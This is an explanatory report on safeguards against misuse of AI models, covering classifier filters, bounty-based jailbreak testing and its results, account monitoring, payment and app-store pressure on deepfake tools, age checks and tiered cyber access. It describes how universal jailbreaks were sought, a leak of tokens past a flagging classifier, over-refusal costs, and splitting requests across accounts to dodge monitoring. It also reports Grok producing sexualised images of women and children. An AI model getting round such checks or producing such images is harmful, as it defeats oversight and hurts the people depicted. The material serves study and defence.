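Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical. An input classifier scores how likely the request is to be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold the company chose, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the request goes to the main model, which may still decline because of its refusal training.

If the model begins to answer, an output classifier checks the text as it appears. Chatbots show their answers a few words at a time, and holding back each answer until it was complete would make the service feel slow. Anthropic's output classifier therefore estimates, after every token, how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate crosses a threshold. The user may already have read part of the answer by then.

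All of this takes seconds. The slower checks need a record of the exchange, so companies keep conversations for a time, which somewhat reduces users' privacy. Monitoring software searches an account's whole record for patterns such as repeated flags or large numbers of nearly identical messages. It passes suspicious accounts to human reviewers, who can look for an innocent explanation. For example, a reviewer may close the case if the person asking about restricted chemicals has spent months asking about waste disposal rules, but can suspend the account if the person has reworded the same question thirty times to hide its purpose.

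The public knows far less about these later steps than about the classifiers. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that, apart from a Microsoft and OpenAI report on hacking groups, developers disclosed too little for anyone to tell how well monitoring and detection worked. Suspending a user does little if they can easily open a new account, so suspension works better when the company knows who its customers are.

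### Classifiers trained from written rules

The most detailed public evidence on classifiers comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the system should allow and what it should block. For example, the list allowed explaining the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. A language model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, combined them with known jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give answers its safeguards should block), and used the results to train one classifier for requests and one for answers. To cover a new danger, the company can change the list and generate new examples, which is much faster than retraining the main model.

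Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered rewards of up to $15,000. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice planning an attack would need reliable answers at many steps. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten questions at even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though participants did extract some harmful information. The researchers traced one apparent success to an installation error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. An operator can correct a fault like this for every user at once because it controls the servers.

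The prototype refused too many legitimate requests to be practical for everyday use, so the researchers trained an improved version and tested it automatically, using jailbreaks they had kept out of its training. The system refused more than 95% of these attacks with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Human testers did their thousands of hours of testing on the stricter prototype, not on this version with the tolerable refusal rate.

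### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began *Constitutional Classifiers++* by testing the earlier design further. Attackers found 13 high-risk weaknesses, each of which drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Four of them worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Part of the trouble was that the output classifier judged each answer without the request, and some harmful answers look innocent on their own. The new design judges the request and answer together.

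It also saves money by checking in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes, so it costs almost nothing. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system decides those cases by combining both scores. Anthropic ran this system for a month alongside its public service. The company also paid people to attack it, as it had with the intermediate versions:

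| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| The same, in two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. If the earlier design still added about a quarter to the cost of running the model, the final one would add less than 1%, which removes a common commercial excuse for not using such filters. The fall in refusals is smaller than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 study, but in their own tests, a version of the earlier design had a rate of only 0.073%.

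The evidence for greater security is weaker. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk weakness, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance, even at that rate. Specialists outside the reward programme also used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version that paid testers had failed to break completely.

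An attacker who gets past a classifier can still get worse answers than an ordinary user. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two attacks of the kinds the earlier design was vulnerable to. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. A novice who can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones would get unreliable help from such a model. However, the gap between the two scores suggests that someone may find an attack that lowers accuracy less.

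All these tests concerned weapons of mass destruction, where the forbidden subject is fairly distinct. They provide little evidence of how well a classifier would work against fraud, where the forbidden text may be identical to permitted text, as with phishing.

### How long expert testers need

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides a check on companies' own results. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

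The improvement is uneven. Xander Davies of AISI, in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, said one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributed the difference to companies' investment in safeguards for a narrow set of subjects, not to the models' growing abilities. If that is right, hosted models won't become harder to misuse simply because they become more capable, and a company that wants the same protection against fraud or hacking has to invest in it separately.

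Companies also differ in how well their safeguards work. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026 the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be defeated for under $300. So a given operator may not use good controls even though they exist.

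Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and software can keep trying for longer than a person would. On a live service, though, hours of failed attempts also produce many flagged requests. If somebody is watching for them, a filter that delays an attacker for five hours gives the company that long to notice the account.

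### Why most alarms are false

Serious misuse is difficult to detect because it is rare. Suppose that 10 in every million requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. In a million requests, it will flag an average of 9.5 malicious ones and about 1,000 legitimate ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests is malicious, even though the classifier is correct on about 99.9% of requests.

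In general, if a share *p* of requests is malicious, and the classifier catches a share *t* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the proportion of alarms that are true is

*p* × *t* / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

Here *p* is so small that catching more attacks barely raises the share of alarms that are true. A classifier that caught all 10 attacks would still raise 1,000 false alarms. For half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 105,000.

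A company's reasonable response to an alarm depends on the proportion of alarms that are false. Blocking one answer is a mild response, so a company may accept a thousand needless refusals in a million requests to stop nine attempts to make a weapon. Suspending a thousand innocent customers, or reporting them to the police, would be indefensible. Sending every alarm to a human reviewer is expensive, because at five minutes each, the alarms from one million requests would take about 84 hours to review.

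Monitoring whole accounts greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose the million requests come from 20,000 accounts that make 50 requests each, and one account makes all 10 malicious requests. The company opens a case only when an account gets at least three flags. The malicious account is almost certain to reach three, while each innocent account has about a 1 in 53,000 chance. On average, the company would open 0.4 cases on innocent accounts. A reviewer would then have one or two files to read instead of a thousand alarms, with the same classifier.

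False flags are not spread randomly across innocent accounts, although this calculation assumes they are. A toxicologist or computer security tester may ask suspicious-looking questions all day, and will collect three flags long before most customers collect one. Human reviewers are needed largely for such users, and verified access could spare these users some of the trouble. An attacker who knows how the system works can also spread ten requests over ten accounts so that none reaches three flags. To counter this, the company needs a way to link accounts to one another or to a real person.

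### Anthropic's release pause

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard it believed more capable models required. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had paused general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". The pause delayed some launches.

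In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's latest model. He said no specific incident had prompted that delay, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The length of the pause on general release depends on how quickly the classifiers improve.

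The pause qualifies the claim that operators can repair safeguards quickly. A company may close a known gap within a day, but raising a whole system to a higher standard took Anthropic long enough to disrupt its launches. The required standard also rises as models make misuse more harmful. If a new model makes each successful misuse ten times as harmful, a filter has to let through a tenth as many to keep the expected harm the same. A classifier that was adequate for last year's model can therefore be inadequate for a new one, even if no one has found a new way past it.

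It also suggests how much Anthropic relies on this layer. The company also has refusal training, account monitoring and the power to suspend users, but it apparently didn't consider those sufficient for the new models, since weak classifiers were a reason to hold them back. This makes its defence in depth less reassuring, because the failure of one layer is enough to stop a release.

Anthropic could at least keep the new models from the public while it worked on the filters. But the decision was expensive and voluntary, and it binds nobody else. A competitor with weaker filters can release a similar model in the meantime, and people can still download open-weight substitutes. Amodei wants legislation to cover the whole industry. Ortutay reports that one of the proposals would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless their safety and security have improved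 to match.

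## The case for controls at model hubs, app stores and other intermediaries

Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over them, but most people who might misuse the model never handle the weights. A teenager who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate will probably search for an app, install it and pay a few dollars rather than download a model and learn to fine-tune it. The teenager relies on a search engine, an app store and a payment company, and any of them could refuse. People who favour controls at intermediaries argue that pressure on a few of these businesses works even when the weights are public, because casual users depend on whoever makes a tool easy to find, run and pay for.

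Sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people made without their consent, are the best-documented test of this argument. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies behind them into 11 categories, from training datasets to payment processors. Many of the small sites involved rely on the same large companies. The paper cites an audit of 85 "nudify" websites, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account.

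### A few models and a few places to find them

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, argue that the choices of a small number of developers and hubs largely determine how easy such abuse is. They first compare two still-image models. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2 as a hosted model with filters on requests and results. Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that people used it on any scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. Four months later Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter that users could switch off, and versions of that model became leading tools for making such images.

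Stability AI then filtered sexual images out of the training data for its second generation. On Civitai, a hub where people share altered models, Kamachee and colleagues counted 186 variants of that generation tagged as sexual, compared with 37,075 for the first. After users complained, the company appears to have resumed training on sexual images for a later model, SDXL, which had 19,015 such variants. Users also found the second generation poor at drawing celebrities and imitating artists, which probably explains part of its low count.

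The video models of 2025 were similarly concentrated. Among ten popular open-weight families, Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of search results for sexual video models on Civitai and a site that archives its files, and 41% of results for other video models. Wan had produced 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai but also 91% of the rest, so its dominance there mostly reflects its general popularity. That weakens the suggestion that poor safeguards drew people to it. This concentration still supports the broader argument about bottlenecks, because a better safeguard in one model would have affected nearly all the videos on the site.

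### What payment companies changed at Civitai

Most of these files are adapters, small add-ons that fine-tune a model to draw a certain person or style. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports almost 35,000 that reproduced identifiable people, mostly on Civitai, with just under 15 million downloads in total. Of those analysed, 96% depicted women. Almost half of the uploaders had shared only one, but one user had uploaded 975. Wagner and Cetinic's *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) gives a similar count of 33,804, about 15% of the Civitai files in its survey.

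Civitai relied on payments from users, who bought a site currency, Buzz, to generate images and could offer bounties for content they wanted someone else to make. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) found no bounty feature on comparable sites. In 2025 payment companies began to press Civitai about its content. Civitai first banned several sexual themes, stopped people earning money from content that showed real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor left anyway, and card payments stopped on 23 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

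That month Civitai banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the site cited new laws in the United States and Europe as well as the payment companies, so the payment companies were not the only cause. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, which the developers of the underlying models could not have done.

But Civitai had given uploaders some notice, and hundreds of users organised to save the files. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that over 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face, a much larger hub. The reporter found them by comparing a list of the deleted models with an archive that these users had built. They amount to about a tenth of what Civitai deleted, and the proportion that survived could be higher because other copies may exist elsewhere. Users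 probably saved the most popular files first, and one file can serve thousands of people, so the proportion of files that survived is a poor measure of how much misuse continued.

The copies had become much harder to find. Uploaders gave them names like "Test model", and searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not bring them up. People had to know about the separate archive site and look up the model there. A committed user can do this in minutes, but someone acting on a passing impulse may never learn that the archive exists.

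Removing a file that has already spread should still stop some people from using it, because finding a copy takes more effort. This is Kamachee and colleagues' main reply to the objection that removal is pointless by then. They note that a substantial fraction of the people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers, many with little technical skill. They compare removal with measures against film and music piracy, where one study found that taking links to pirated copies out of search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, although anyone determined could still find the copies. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, since a would-be pirate can buy the film instead, while a person who wants to humiliate a classmate has no lawful substitute.

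People who lack the skill to make such images can also ask someone else to make them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) identifies 61 active providers on the anonymous forum 4chan who make these images, encourage more requests and train new providers. Making the tools harder to use does little to stop people who get images this way.

### Payment companies as censors

A payment company can put a business in difficulty within days without having to prove anything first, which makes it an effective but dangerous gatekeeper. Before Civitai banned models of real people, it banned fetish themes whose depiction harms no identifiable person. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes similar pressure on Itch.io, a shop for independent games. In September 2026 the Japanese site pixivFANBOX, where fans pay artists, suspended works of sexual and violent fiction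 and openly named payment processors as the cause. *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction* (Amber V, 2026) reported that the suspensions included posts that were years old.

The people affected often can't find out what they did wrong. When the payment company Stripe dropped WishTender, a gift-list service popular with sex workers, WishTender's announcement mentioned an unexpected policy change without saying what it was. A reporter for 404 Media had to compare old versions of Stripe's terms to find a likely explanation, a new ban on "fetish services".

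A company that is strict with lawful businesses can still miss abusive ones. Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, told 404 Media that nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses in its survey reported being banned by Stripe. Meanwhile, Stripe was earning money from AI platforms that people used to make sexual images without consent. A payment company can easily apply a general rule against sexual content from a distance, but it usually can't tell whether the people depicted consented, which is what matters here.

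These examples count against vague rules more than against all action by payment companies. A ban on selling tools that make fake nude images of real people covers far less lawful expression than a ban on fetishes, and a company could give its reasons and hear appeals. In 2025 the attorneys general of 47 American states asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to look for sellers of deepfake tools and remove them. If governments want companies to do this, they could define the prohibited trade in law, so that a business cut off by mistake could cite the definition when it contests the decision.

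### Hubs that store models and hubs that run them

Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent. In 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found models on the site for making pornographic images of female celebrities, including at least one who was a minor in the source material. Some models that broke the policy stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

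Besides storing files, Hugging Face offers Spaces, free demonstrations that let visitors run a model in their browser window without installing anything. It had about 1.5 million of them in July 2026. When the European non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular Spaces for editing images, seven undressed a woman in response to a plain six-word request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). The researchers also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces and found that only 3% showed any evidence of checking results and none checked requests, according to a letter to the company's chief executive published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

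To measure demand, AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face. Its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that 73% of the requests these Spaces received were sexual, and that 83% of those, or about six in ten of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. People who choose an unfamiliar image editor on Hugging Face aren't typical of people who edit photographs, but they are the people a filter on such a service would affect.

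A hub that only stores a model has to guess from its name, description and examples how people will use it, but one that runs the model can examine each request and result, as the operator of a hosted chatbot can. It can also test new tools automatically. Because people also make explicit images for consensual reasons, Bouchaud and Faddoul's *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* proposes checking both whether the result is explicit and whether the person in the original photograph is still recognisable in it. This check would not flag tools that draw imaginary people.

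Delisting is harder when the same model has both good and bad uses. In November 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had removed one model whose maker marketed it for cyberattacks. In July the site had held more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. A security tester may want such a model for lawful work, so the tag alone is poor evidence of bad intent. If a hub removed only models with incriminating descriptions, uploaders would also learn to leave out the incriminating details.

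### App stores and the apps they remove

App stores can remove nudify apps but have a financial reason not to. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. The apps had been downloaded more than 705 million times and had earned $117 million, part of which went to the two stores. The download count overstates the misuse, because the apps may have other functions that most users wanted. Both companies removed dozens of apps, but only after journalists wrote about them.

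A store can most easily reject an app that advertises the forbidden function. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) audited face-swapping apps with more innocent descriptions and found most of them unsafe. These apps put one person's face on another's body, which can be a joke or a way to make a sexual deepfake. Reviewers who read only the descriptions would miss the unsafe apps, so a store would have to test what each app produces.

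An app store may influence a large company more by threatening to remove its app than by removing it. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of women and children, at a rate of thousands an hour. In January X limited the feature on its network to paying subscribers, but it remained free on Grok's own app and website. NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store. Yet Apple and Google had kept both X and Grok available in early January, while campaigners asked why. Removing a famous app is riskier for a store than removing an obscure one, because it upsets customers and a powerful business partner.

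Many nudify services also operate as websites, so they don't need an app store. They find customers partly by paying commissions for referrals. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined six sections of the discussion site Reddit, where 1,543 of 17,386 users had mentioned a commercial nudify app. Two-thirds of those 1,543 users had also posted a referral link, which typically rewards the person who shares it. Reddit can remove these links, and a payment company can cut off the nudify service that pays for them.

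### When a host or supplier withdraws

Civitai had already lost a supplier in December 2023, when OctoML, which provided the computing for its image generator, ended the relationship after reports that users were making images that could count as child sexual abuse material. According to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*, OctoML had at first planned to stay and add safeguards. Civitai carried on with other suppliers. Cloud computing is competitive, so losing one host is usually less serious than losing access to card payments.

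MrDeepfakes, the largest site devoted to sexual deepfakes, had more than 650,000 users when it closed in May 2025, and it did not recover. The site said that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently and that it had lost data. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three other sites over the following months. They estimated how much deepfake activity each would have had otherwise from activity in the same site's sections for other pornography. On one forum, the deepfake section had about 737 more posts a week than estimated.

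Users moving from MrDeepfakes can explain only part of the increase. The site had received 48,734 posts in seven years, or about 134 a week. Even if every contributor had moved to that one forum and kept posting at the same average rate, they would account for less than a fifth of the increase. The rise there also began before the closure. Growing demand and better tools were therefore probably a large part of the cause. The study can't show how much worse things would have been had MrDeepfakes stayed open.

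### Warnings on a search engine

A search engine can remove a result, move it down the page or show a warning beside it. Ding and colleagues cite an audit in which searches for nudify tools on Google, Yahoo and Bing each led to at least one such tool within the first 20 results. Better evidence on warnings comes from searches for child sexual abuse material, a related problem.

Google has shown a warning above the results of searches for child sexual abuse material since 2013, in recent years about 20 million times a month. The old version mostly told people how to report illegal material. In February 2025 Google changed it in several countries to emphasise the consequences of looking for such material and to link to confidential help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people who made one such search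 made another in the same session.

They used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in countries that received the new warning with the change over the same period in countries that did not:

effect = (*T*₂ − *T*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁).

*T*₁ and *T*₂ are the shares of sessions with a repeat search before and after the switch in the countries that got the new warning. *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the same shares in the comparison countries. Subtracting the change in the comparison countries removes trends common to both groups, provided the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. The analysis covered about 697,000 sessions in nine countries with the new warning and 372,000 in five comparison countries.

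The new warning reduced repeat searches by 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0), or about one fewer session with a repeat search for every 26 that displayed the new message. When Umbach and colleagues analyzed only European countries, the reduction was 5.6 points. People clicked a link to a help service in 0.73% of sessions.

These figures measure the benefit of a better warning over an older one, so having any warning at all could have a larger effect. They could also overstate the lasting benefit, since each session ends within a day and someone who gave up on Google may have continued elsewhere. The researchers had only about three weeks of data from before the switch, and several of them work for Google. Still, they observed the behavior of a very large number of people, and changing the message did not reduce those people's access to lawful material.

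### Filters on a household's internet connection

Many internet providers and software companies also sell filters that sit between a family and the internet and block categories of websites. Parents use them to keep children from seeing pornography. Przybylski and Nash (2018), in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*, compared families with and without these filters. They first explored survey data from across the European Union, then ran a preregistered study in Britain, fixing their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

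In the European data, between 17 and 77 households would have to use a filter to spare one young person an encounter with sexual material, which corresponds to a reduction in risk of between 5.9 and 1.3 percentage points. The British study found no significant protection. Both studies compared families that had chosen for themselves whether to use a filter. Some parents may install one because their child has already seen something, which would make filters look less effective than they are.

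Filters also block harmless pages, such as sites about sexual health, and may give parents unwarranted confidence. Without such drawbacks for the other 76 households, even 77 households for each child spared might be acceptable. The comparison with AI misuse is also loose, because a household filter can block a nudify website whose address is on its list but will normally let through a general chatbot or image editor that can produce the same picture.

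### Checking age once, on the device

Instead of having every app or website ask for a user's age, the company that makes the device's operating system or runs its app store could ask once and pass the answer on. A chatbot company could then apply stricter limits to a 14-year-old without collecting a birth certificate. California and Texas have both legislated for this, in very different ways:

| | California (AB 1043) | Texas (SB 2420) |
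|---|---|---|
| Who must ask | Operating system providers | App stores |
| How they establish age | The account holder enters it when setting up the device | A "commercially reasonable" method of verification |
| What the app learns | One of four age brackets | The age category and whether a parent has consented |
| Parental consent | Not required | Required for a minor's downloads and purchases |
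| Status | Signed in October 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 | Due to start on 1 January 2026; a federal judge blocked it in December 2025 and Texas appealed |

California's four age brackets are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and adult. App developers must request the age signal, and once they receive it, they can no longer claim not to know the user's age. The operating system doesn't check the age entered, so the scheme works best when a parent sets up the child's phone.

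Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has campaigned for age checks and parental approval in app stores. It argues that parents would rather deal with one system than with dozens of apps, and that the stores already hold much of the necessary information. Apple replies that only a few apps need to know a customer's age. It compares the app store to a mall, where a shop selling alcohol checks its customers' ages but the mall doesn't check everyone who visits the food court. Google has objected that proposals like Meta's would tell every developer which users are children, including developers with no need to know. Each company would assign the heaviest duty to somebody else, but Google and Meta both supported California's lighter scheme.

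Civil-liberties groups object mainly to making age checks a condition of access to lawful speech. A student group and a technology trade association whose members include Apple and Google challenged the Texas law in court. Judge Robert Pitman compared the law to requiring every bookshop to check each customer's age at the door and get a parent's permission before a minor could come in or buy a book. The comparison fits because the Texas law covered news and language-learning apps as well as nudify apps. It fits California's law less well because that state lets 15-year-olds download any app without permission, although an app may still restrict teenagers once it receives their age.

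An age signal would help most with misuse by minors, who are part of the deepfake problem. It would not address misuse by adults, and children might bypass it by opening a nudify site in a browser. California's law also lets developers decide, subject to other laws, what users in each age bracket may do. An age signal will not make a nudify app safer if the app accepts children anyway, so somebody still has to remove it from the store.

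## The case for checking who the user is

A request to find the weak points in a program may come from the engineer who maintains it or from someone who plans to break into it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses nearly the same example to explain why limits on hacking have tended to obstruct honest work. A filter that checks only the text can't help the engineer while blocking the attacker, because both want the same answer. Age raises a similar problem, because the same sexual role-play with a chatbot can be harmless to a 30-year-old but harm a 13-year-old.

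A company that knows nothing about its users has to set one rule for all of them. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, explains that, as far as the company knew, nobody had developed strong enough safeguards against misuse of its most capable model, and that making them precise as well was a major challenge. A company can instead keep the strict rule for strangers and relax it for people whose work it has checked. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rests on the same idea, that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user.

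Suppose 1,000 people ask for a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and 50 are attackers while the rest are defenders. A check that passes 90% of defenders and 10% of attackers will admit 855 defenders and 5 attackers. Attackers then make up about 0.6% of the people with full access, down from 5% of those who asked. Compared with giving everyone full access, the check keeps out 45 attackers but turns away 95 defenders; compared with refusing everyone, it admits 855 defenders but lets in 5 attackers. The case for checking is therefore strongest where defenders gain a lot from the full model and a single attacker can't do catastrophic harm, which fits most hacking better than it fits biological weapons.

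### How old someone is and who they are

An age check establishes only whether a user is old enough, and the answer is the same for hundreds of millions of people. Identity verification establishes which person or organisation an account belongs to. People confuse the two partly because a passport can establish both, but a company that only wants to keep children out of sexual conversations doesn't need to know anyone's name.

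Age and identity checks don't reveal what a person intends, since a fraudster can be an adult with a valid passport. Verifying identity helps indirectly, because the company can then look up an applicant's employer and professional record, and can find them again if something goes wrong. One age check can be enough for an adult, but a security tester who changes jobs may lose the reason for special access.

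Both kinds of check also need a rule for people who decline them. A British code on children's data, for example, lets services that children are likely to use either treat every user as a child or reliably tell children from adults. A company that vets security professionals does something similar when it gives everyone else the restricted model.

### Documents, faces, habits and credentials

Document checks provide the strongest evidence of age. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user usually photographs a passport or driving licence, though some systems read the chip inside it, which is harder to fake. Since anyone can hold up somebody else's licence, many services also ask for a live selfie or a short video and compare the face with the one on the document. The company doing the check sees far more than the user's age, though.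 People without documents also can't pass, and German law, for instance, requires an identity document only from the age of 16.

Instead of sending documents to another company, a user can log in to one that has already seen them, such as a bank or mobile operator, and have it confirm their age. A bank's confirmation is about as reliable as a document check if the bank examined official documents when it opened the account. However, depending on the design, the bank may learn which site the user wants to visit.

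Facial age estimation requires no documents. Software trained on many photographs of people of known age estimates the user's age from a selfie. Lueks and colleagues rate its reliability as low to medium, mainly because it is least accurate for teenagers and young adults, whose ages matter most for these checks. In 2024 tests by NIST, the American standards agency, no algorithm placed even 35% of 13-year-olds within a year of their true age.

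A company can estimate whether a user is a child or an adult from how they use their account, without asking them to provide anything. It can revise the estimate as evidence accumulates, but it has little evidence when an account is new, and it has to analyse everyone's behaviour to find the minors.

With a reusable credential, a user goes through a reliable check once and stores the result, usually on a phone. Each site then receives confirmation that the user is over 18, and cryptography can hide everything else on the user's identity document. In an Australian survey that Lueks and colleagues cite, people of all ages were more comfortable with these credentials than with any other method. A credential is only as reliable as the original check, so the issuer still has to examine a document or ask someone who has.

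### Why a 22-year-old may need a passport

A service that estimates users' ages has to set a minimum estimated age for entry. If it chooses 18, it will admit many 17-year-olds who look slightly older. It can instead set the threshold at 25 and ask anyone below it for an identity document, as some shops do with customers who look under 25.

Suppose that errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the person's true age, with a standard deviation of σ years. The chance that someone of age *a* passes a threshold of *T* is

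1 − Φ((*T* − *a*) / σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With σ = 3, a 17-year-old facing a threshold of 18 passes if the software overestimates by at least a third of a standard deviation, which happens about 37% of the time. These are the results for three thresholds:

| Threshold | 17-year-old passes | 22-year-old fails | 30-year-old fails |
|---|---|---|---|
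| 18 | 37% | 9% | under 0.01% |
| 21 | 9% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 84% | 5% |

Raising the threshold from 18 to 25 cuts the 17-year-old's chance of passing by a factor of almost 100. But the 22-year-old, who is an adult, now fails 84% of the time and has to show a document. The method is meant to spare people from showing documents, but it mostly spares those over 30. A 22-year-old without a passport or driving licence will usually be shut out.

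A standard deviation of 3 years is also somewhat optimistic for teenagers. In the NIST tests, even the best algorithms missed their ages by an average of about 3 to 5 years. If errors are normally distributed, the average miss is about 0.8 of the standard deviation, which implies standard deviations of roughly 3.8 to 6.3 years. A 17-year-old would then pass a threshold of 25 between 1.7% and 10% of the time. These percentages are rough, because newer software may do better and real errors may not be normally distributed.

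An accuracy figure also means little without its threshold. In the table, software with the same margin of error catches 63% of 17-year-olds at one threshold and 99.6% at another. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) quotes the age-estimation company Yoti's success rate of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds but does not give the threshold.

### Anthropic's three tiers for security work

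Tiered access gives vetted users capabilities that the company blocks for everyone else. Anthropic began doing this for cybersecurity in April 2026 with two programmes. Project Glasswing gave its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, about 40 of them according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on less powerful models for a wider group. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded the second programme, added Mythos models to it, and divided it into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, its guide for applicants, sets out the terms:

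| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| What they must show | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Also evidence of professional testing | Also authority to test such systems, and a need that the tier below doesn't meet |
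| Most users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access (a red team attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses), a testing firm can qualify by showing a recognised accreditation or credit for a recently reported flaw. A smaller firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, describes its services publicly, has at least two testers with professional certificates, and can supply a recent report, contract or client reference. These are sensible tests of whether a business is real, though they favour established firms over talented newcomers.

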